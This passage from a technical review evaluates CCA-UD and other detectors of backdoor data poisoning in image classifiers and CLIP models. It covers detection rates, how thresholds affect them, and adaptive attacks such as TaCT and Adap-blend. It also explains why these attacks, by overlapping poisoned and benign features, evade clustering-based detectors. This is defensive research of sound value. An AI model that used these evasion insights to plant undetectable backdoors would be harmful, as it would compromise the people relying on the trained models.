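Activation clustering fails at both low and high α, for different reasons. At low α, k-means does not isolate the poisoned samples, so the AUC is close to chance. At α = 0.359 it isolates them almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), but the defender flags nothing because the smaller cluster holds about 36% of the class, and she flags it only if it holds less than 33.5%. At α = 0.55 the clusters are still correct, but the benign samples now form the smaller one, so the method ranks nearly all of them as more suspicious than the poisoned samples and the AUC is 0.001.

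SCAn fails in the same way when poisoned samples are in the majority. At α = 0.55, it flagged all the benign samples in the target class and almost none of the poisoned ones. CCA-UD avoids this mistake because its centroid test does not depend on cluster size.

CCA-UD was also the least affected when few samples were poisoned. With the ramp on mislabelled digits, its TPR fell to 87.1% at α = 0.035, the lowest ratio listed, where Beatrix caught 42.3% and SCAn 22.2%. Guo reports a much weaker result at α = 0.05, where CCA-UD caught only 64.2% of the correctly labelled digits with the patch, with an AUC of 0.809. The attack succeeded for only two target classes at that ratio, so a single bad case could account for the low average. The table in the revised paper starts at α = 0.069, where the TPR was 95.2%, so it omits this result.

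### Was CCA-UD always the best?

CCA-UD did not come first in every test Guo and colleagues report, although they describe it as "always outperforming the state of the art techniques". For the patch on correctly labelled digits, the average AUC was 0.990 for Beatrix, 0.984 for SCAn and 0.981 for CCA-UD. Beatrix was also slightly ahead on faces with three triggers. On clothes, activation clustering had an AUC of 1.000 at α = 0.186, 0.258 and 0.359, while CCA-UD had between 0.996 and 0.998.

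These gaps are tiny, and the AUC is not the only measure that matters. At the chosen thresholds, CCA-UD caught more of the correctly labelled digits than Beatrix did at every α in the revised table. Its lead over SCAn is less clear. At α = 0.096, SCAn caught 95.9% of these digits without flagging any benign samples in the target class, while CCA-UD caught 95.1% and flagged 5% of the benign ones. A fairer claim would be that CCA-UD was the most consistent of the five methods. Each of the others did badly on at least one task or range of α, while CCA-UD had only the one poor result at α = 0.05.

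Guo did not test activation clustering in its best form. He reduced the features to two dimensions with principal component analysis, whereas Chen and colleagues had used independent component analysis and ten dimensions. He also judged clusters only by relative size, although Chen and colleagues had found exclusionary reclassification to be the best of their three tests. That test might have made the method work on mislabelled digits at α = 0.359 and 0.55, where k-means had already separated the poisoned samples. It could not have helped at low α, where the clustering failed, or against clean-label attacks, because correctly labelled images should be reclassified under their own label.

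The thresholds also favoured CCA-UD. For activation clustering and Cluster Impurity, thresholds meant to give an FPR of 5% often gave 0% on the training data, so the low TPRs of these methods partly reflect thresholds that were too strict. The comparison is still informative, because a defender would face the same problem. It shows that the two older methods are hard to calibrate, which does not mean that they cannot tell poisoned samples from benign ones.

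Beatrix had its worst result on clothes, with an AUC of 0.519. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the length of the feature vectors, which have 9,216 numbers each, because products of such long vectors become uninformative. CCA-UD avoids this problem at the clustering stage by using UMAP. But since the choice of layer makes little difference to CCA-UD, Guo and colleagues could have compared the two methods at a layer with shorter vectors. SCAn has no result on clothes because it ran for more than seven days on a desktop processor.

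The comparison also omits Spectral signatures. Guo and colleagues exclude it and its successor, SPECTRE, because both require an upper bound on the amount of poison. This is a fair objection to using them in practice, but running Spectral signatures with a generous bound would have shown how much CCA-UD gains over a much simpler method.

### The cost of false positives

An FPR of 5% sounds low, but it applies to the whole training set. Take the mislabelled digits with the patch at α = 0.025. The target class has 6,000 benign images, so the number of poisoned ones is

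0.025 ÷ 0.975 × 6,000 ≈ 154

CCA-UD catches 90.8% of the poisoned images, or about 140, and misses 14. The false positive rate is about 5% in the other classes as well, so CCA-UD also flags roughly 3,000 of the 60,000 benign images, and only about one in 22 flagged images is poisoned.

A digit classifier would probably still work well after losing 5% of its training data if the loss were spread evenly, but it may not be. CCA-UD flags whole clusters, and a class of digits with no poisoned samples forms fewer than two clusters on average, so a false alarm could remove most of a class. Flagging whole clusters should also make the FPR change in jumps, yet for digits it stays within a fraction of a percentage point of 5% at almost every α, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

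The FPR is also about 5% on an unpoisoned digit dataset, so a defender cannot conclude that her data contain a backdoor just because CCA-UD flags some samples. She would have to examine the flagged clusters more closely, for instance by checking how far their misclassification ratios exceed the threshold.

CCA-UD wrongly flagged far fewer benign samples on the more realistic images. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 0.3% of the samples in benign classes and 0.2% of the benign samples in the target class. This is fewer than 150 of the 50,000 benign training images, compared with 2,500 at an FPR of 5%. On faces, the FPR was close to zero. The threshold was also set to give an FPR of 5% on these tasks, so a defender with a new dataset could not know in advance whether the FPR would be this low.

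### Does removing the flagged samples remove the backdoor?

All these figures measure detection. Guo and colleagues mention that the defender can remove the flagged samples and retrain, but they do not report the attack success rate or the accuracy of a retrained network. The CCA-UD chapter of Guo's thesis also mentions retraining only as an option for the defender.

In the digit example, the 14 missed images would make up about 0.25% of the target class after the clean-up, a tenth of the original ratio. That is probably too few to plant the backdoor again. Tran and colleagues found that 57 leftover images in a CIFAR-10 class were not enough, although that attack was weak to begin with. The outcome is less certain for the clean-label attack at α = 0.05, where a TPR of 64.2% would leave about 113 of roughly 316 poisoned digits, or 2% of the class. No clean-label attack on digits is reported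 to have succeeded at such a low ratio, but 64.2% is an average of two cases, and one of them may have kept a much larger share of its poisoned images.

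## Attacks that CCA-UD misses, and what it requires

The original experiments on CCA-UD included no attack designed to defeat detectors that rely on feature separability. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tested it against such an attack in *LFPD*, and CCA-UD flagged none of the poisoned images. Wei Guo, the first author of that paper, also led the work on CCA-UD.

### A test with overlapping features

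The test used CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNetV2 network, with aeroplanes as the target class. Poisoned images made up 0.3% of the dataset, which is 150 images and about 3% of the target class. The three attacks, TaCT, Adap-blend and Adap-patch, all make the features of poisoned images overlap with those of benign ones. The table gives the TPR and FPR of four of the six detectors compared.

| Detector | TaCT | Adap-blend | Adap-patch |
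|---|---|---|---|
| CCA-UD | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Beatrix | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.4%, 0.6% |
| ConfusLearn | 100%, 0% | 78.6%, 58.9% | 66.0%, 28.1% |
| LFPD | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.2% |

The paper proposes a new defence, LFPD. ConfusLearn (2023) mixes randomly labelled benign images into the training data, which stops the network from learning the normal classes well but not from learning the backdoor.

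A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the zeros. For each detector, the researchers picked the threshold with the largest gap between TPR and FPR, which a real defender could not do without knowing which images were poisoned. For CCA-UD, the best threshold flagged nothing, so no threshold would have caught a larger share of the poisoned images than of the benign ones. Because CCA-UD flagged nothing, the backdoors survived a step meant to make the network unlearn flagged images, and the attacks still worked on 86%, 80.3% and 65% of triggered images.

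### Dilution of the trigger

Guo, Demontis and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of feature separability. The arithmetic of the centroid test shows why this loss does so much damage. Suppose DBSCAN puts poisoned and benign samples into one cluster, and a fraction p of the cluster is poisoned. If the benign members have the same average features as the reference set, then

β = p × (average of the poisoned samples − average of the reference samples)

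When 3% of the cluster is poisoned, β contains only 3% of the trigger's shift. In the worked example with three classes, the trigger raised the feature z by 8, so β would raise it by 0.24. A class 1 sample's score for class 3 would rise from 1 to 1.48, while its score for class 1 would stay at 10. No sample's predicted class would change, so MR would be zero.

With the clean-label poison in that example, samples start to switch only when more than 56% of the cluster is poisoned. In a real dataset, samples close to a class boundary would switch sooner, but 3% of the shift is unlikely to move many of them. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because CCA-UD flags whole clusters. If one cluster held all 150 poisoned images and 5,000 benign ones, the defender would throw away about 33 benign images for every poisoned one.

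DBSCAN merges the two groups if a dense band of points connects them, even if they don't overlap completely. A smaller radius might keep them separate, but the test used CCA-UD's default settings.

### How much the test shows

None of the three attacks would have counted as successful in the CCA-UD paper, which required a success rate above 90%. TaCT worked on 86.4% of triggered images, Adap-blend on 84.4% and Adap-patch on 66.1%. The test therefore falls outside the conditions for which the paper reported results. The misses still matter, because a backdoor that works two times in three is dangerous, and Guo, Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker could raise the rates for Adap-blend and Adap-patch.

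The original CIFAR-10 experiments also used more poison, with α at least 9.6%, over three times as high as here. A low α does not by itself make CCA-UD fail, since it caught 90.8% of poisoned digits at 2.5%, and 150 images are far more than the 20 that DBSCAN needs for a dense region. But photographs vary more than digits, and a small group may be harder to isolate among them.

The network is a third difference. The original CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG19, whose features are never negative, as CCA-UD assumes. Standard versions of EfficientNetV2 use the SiLU activation function, which can produce slightly negative values. This violates the assumption, although the effect is probably small.

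Testing CCA-UD against an ordinary attack on the same network, with the same number of poisoned images, would have helped to separate these explanations, but Guo, Demontis and colleagues report no such control. If CCA-UD had caught an ordinary patch, the overlap in features would be the most likely cause of the failure. If it had missed the patch too, the cause would be the network or the low α. ConfusLearn's perfect score on TaCT shows that the poisoned images were detectable, but not that CCA-UD could have detected them in this setting.

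CCA-UD clearly fails on these attacks. The cause is not settled, but overlap is still the most likely one, because the attacks were designed to produce it and dilution would lead to this result. Guo worked on both papers, which also makes a careless implementation of CCA-UD less likely.

### Defences that use different features

A better clustering algorithm cannot separate samples whose features coincide. Three newer defences instead use different features, either by changing how the network learns them or by taking them from other layers or an earlier stage of training.

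**LFPD** adds a term to the training objective that pulls together the feature vectors of images that may share a trigger. To find these images, it locates ten corners in each image, which are points where brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and compares the small patches around them with those in other images. Two images that share a trigger tend to have more matching patches than two unrelated images, so the term applies when the number of matches is unusually high. This groups the poisoned images together and separates them from the benign ones. LFPD then uses a benign reference set to model the benign features of each class as a bell-shaped distribution, and flags samples that fit it poorly.

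LFPD is the only one of the three defences that researchers have compared directly with CCA-UD, and it did much better. It caught every poisoned image under all three attacks, with an FPR of at most 0.3%. The threshold was again the best one in hindsight, so a defender should expect somewhat worse results. If the FPR covers the whole training set, 0.3% is about 150 benign images, as many as there were poisoned ones. LFPD also relies on triggers that leave matching corners. A smooth brightness ramp has few, so LFPD might do poorly against an attack that CCA-UD handles well.

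**FLARE** (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) does not change training, but it uses every hidden layer. The paper found that poisoned and benign samples separate at different depths under different attacks, and sometimes hardly at all in the last layers. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each recording where a certain pattern occurs in the image. FLARE puts all the maps on a common scale, takes the most abnormal value from each and joins these values into one long vector per image. It compresses the vectors with UMAP and clusters the whole dataset at once with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that works at many densities. If the benign samples do not form one group, it drops the last layers one by one until they do. Of the two main clusters, it flags the one that stays intact over the wider range of densities, since images with a common trigger should form a tight group.

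Hou and colleagues tested 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. The TPR was above 95% for 21 of them and 80.5% for the other, and the FPR never exceeded 0.3%. The tests included two kinds of attack that do not appear in the CCA-UD experiments. In all-to-all attacks, the trigger makes the model assign samples from each class to the next class, and in untargeted attacks it causes errors without favouring any class. Activation clustering caught less than 1% of the poisoned samples in each of these tests. Hou and colleagues did not include CCA-UD in the comparison.

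On Adap-patch, FLARE had a TPR of 92.1% and an FPR of 1.05% with 10% of the dataset poisoned. CCA-UD's TPR was zero with only 0.3% poisoned, so the two results are not directly comparable. FLARE would have missed about 395 of the 5,000 poisoned images, more than the 150 that planted the same kind of backdoor in the 2024 test. Hou and colleagues do not report whether the backdoor survived retraining in this case.

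**Cluster Segregation Concealment** clusters features early in training. *CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trigger is easier to learn than a natural class, so poisoned images form a separate group before the network can tell benign images apart. After each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), the method reduces the features of the second-to-last layer to a few dimensions and runs DBSCAN on the whole dataset. It treats any cluster except the largest as suspicious if the cluster contains images from only one class or from every class. When training ends, it moves all the suspicious images to an extra class and retrains only the final layer, so that the network assigns triggered images to the extra class instead of the attacker's target.

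Across four datasets and twelve attacks, Shi and colleagues' method reduced the average attack success rate from over 96% to below 0.2%. Adap-blend was the hardest of the ten attacks in the detection test. The method found 84.6% of Adap-blend's poisoned images, and 98.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Retraining the final layer still stopped the backdoor from working. Shi and colleagues compared their detector with activation clustering and spectral signatures, among others, but not with CCA-UD. They also varied the amount of poison for four ordinary attacks, but never below 1% of the dataset.

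Cluster Segregation Concealment has a weakness that FLARE was designed to avoid. Hou and colleagues found that networks learn all-to-all and untargeted backdoors more slowly than benign classes, so the poisoned images in these attacks may not form a separate group in the first ten epochs.

All three defences still need some feature space in which poisoned and benign samples differ. The defence in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), designed for networks that learn a series of tasks, has the same requirement. Its analysis formally assumes a gap between the centres of the clean and poisoned features.

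### What the defender needs

CCA-UD's most demanding requirement is a benign reference set. Guo and colleagues drew theirs at random from data they knew to be clean, apparently 100 samples per class. A defender who distrusts her training data has to find clean samples elsewhere or check samples by eye, which may miss a faint trigger. FLARE and Cluster Segregation Concealment don't need a reference set.

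The test can still work if a few reference samples are poisoned. If a tenth of the reference samples for the target class contain the trigger, the subtraction removes a tenth of the trigger from β. In the worked example, the clean-label cluster's shift would fall from 8 to 7.2, and every sample would still switch. Reference samples from a different source could cause more trouble. If the reference photographs came from another camera, β would include the difference between the cameras even for benign clusters, which might cause false alarms. The defender would not notice this when setting the threshold, because she uses only the reference set to set it. The published experiments cover neither problem.

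CCA-UD also requires full access to the network, so someone who can only send images to a model and read its outputs cannot use it.

A defender who wants a clean network has to train twice, although the analysis between the two runs can take much less time than training. For FLARE, which also relies on UMAP and density-based clustering, Hou and colleagues measured 180 seconds of analysis after 1,365 seconds of training on CIFAR-10. Cluster Segregation Concealment avoids the second run by retraining only the final layer, and took 35 minutes in total, compared with 29 minutes for ordinary training.

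Both the clustering and the centroid test need class labels, so CCA-UD cannot be applied directly to data without classes, such as images with free-text captions.

### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used method of training on captioned images, trains one network for images and another for text so that an image and its caption receive similar feature vectors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied backdoor detection for CLIP, where poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough to implant a backdoor. Many existing detectors need class labels, so the researchers tested only those that could run without them. They did not test CCA-UD.

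Two detectors developed for labelled data gave poor or uneven results. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags samples with unusually low training loss, never had an AUC above 0.66. Cognitive Distillation, which flags images whose classification depends on a very small part of the picture, did well on most attacks with a ResNet-50 as the image network. But its AUC fell to 0.49 on a clean-label attack, and to 0.08 on a simple patch when the image network was a vision transformer.

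General-purpose outlier detectors worked better. They compare each image with its nearest neighbours in a random batch of the data. At such low poisoning rates, a batch rarely contains two poisoned images, so a poisoned image has no close neighbours and stands out. CCA-UD also flags isolated points, so its clustering step might help here, but the centroid test would need a replacement for the classes.

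The outlier detectors' performance also depended on the type of network. One of the best, a measure of local density called SLOF, had an AUC of at least 0.97 on every attack with ResNet-50, but only 0.71 on the clean-label attack with the vision transformer. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time, so its poisoned images may have left a weaker trace. Even so, a detector tested on convolutional networks may not do as well on transformers.

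Huang and colleagues also found what appears to be an accidental backdoor in a public dataset. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, and a pattern recovered from a model trained on the data changed the classification of 92% of test images. So even data that nobody has deliberately attacked may be unsafe to use as a benign reference set without checking.

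### Realistic benchmarks and untested models

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They found that good results on simple benchmarks did not carry over to realistic ones. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The review drew its papers almost entirely from nine conferences, so it did not assess CCA-UD, which appeared in a journal.

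The criticism partly applies to CCA-UD. The original experiments included clean-label attacks, which Abad and colleagues say most papers neglect. But the experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three other datasets with no more than 16 classes each, and the number of classes could affect the centroid test. Suppose an untargeted trigger spreads samples evenly over all classes. With ten classes, MR would be about 10%, above the thresholds of 2% and 5% used in those experiments. With 100 classes, it would be about 1%, and CCA-UD would miss the cluster unless the defender set a lower threshold based on her benign data.

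Guo and colleagues left vision transformers, generative models and sequence models for future work, and no later test of CCA-UD on any of them appears to have been published. Vision transformers can classify images, so the method could be adapted to them fairly directly, but the ReLU step would have to change because their features can be negative. A sequence model that sorts texts into categories also has the classes that CCA-UD needs. Since a model that generates text or images lacks these classes, the defender would need another way to measure what β does to the output.

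The closest evidence from outside image classification concerns only the clustering step. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defence for security classifiers that uses OPTICS, a density-based algorithm that handles clusters of different densities better than DBSCAN. The defence clusters the data's own features instead of a network's activations, so it also works with classifiers other than neural networks. It reliably gathered the poisoned samples into a few clusters, but it chose which clusters to remove using a different scoring system from CCA-UD's.
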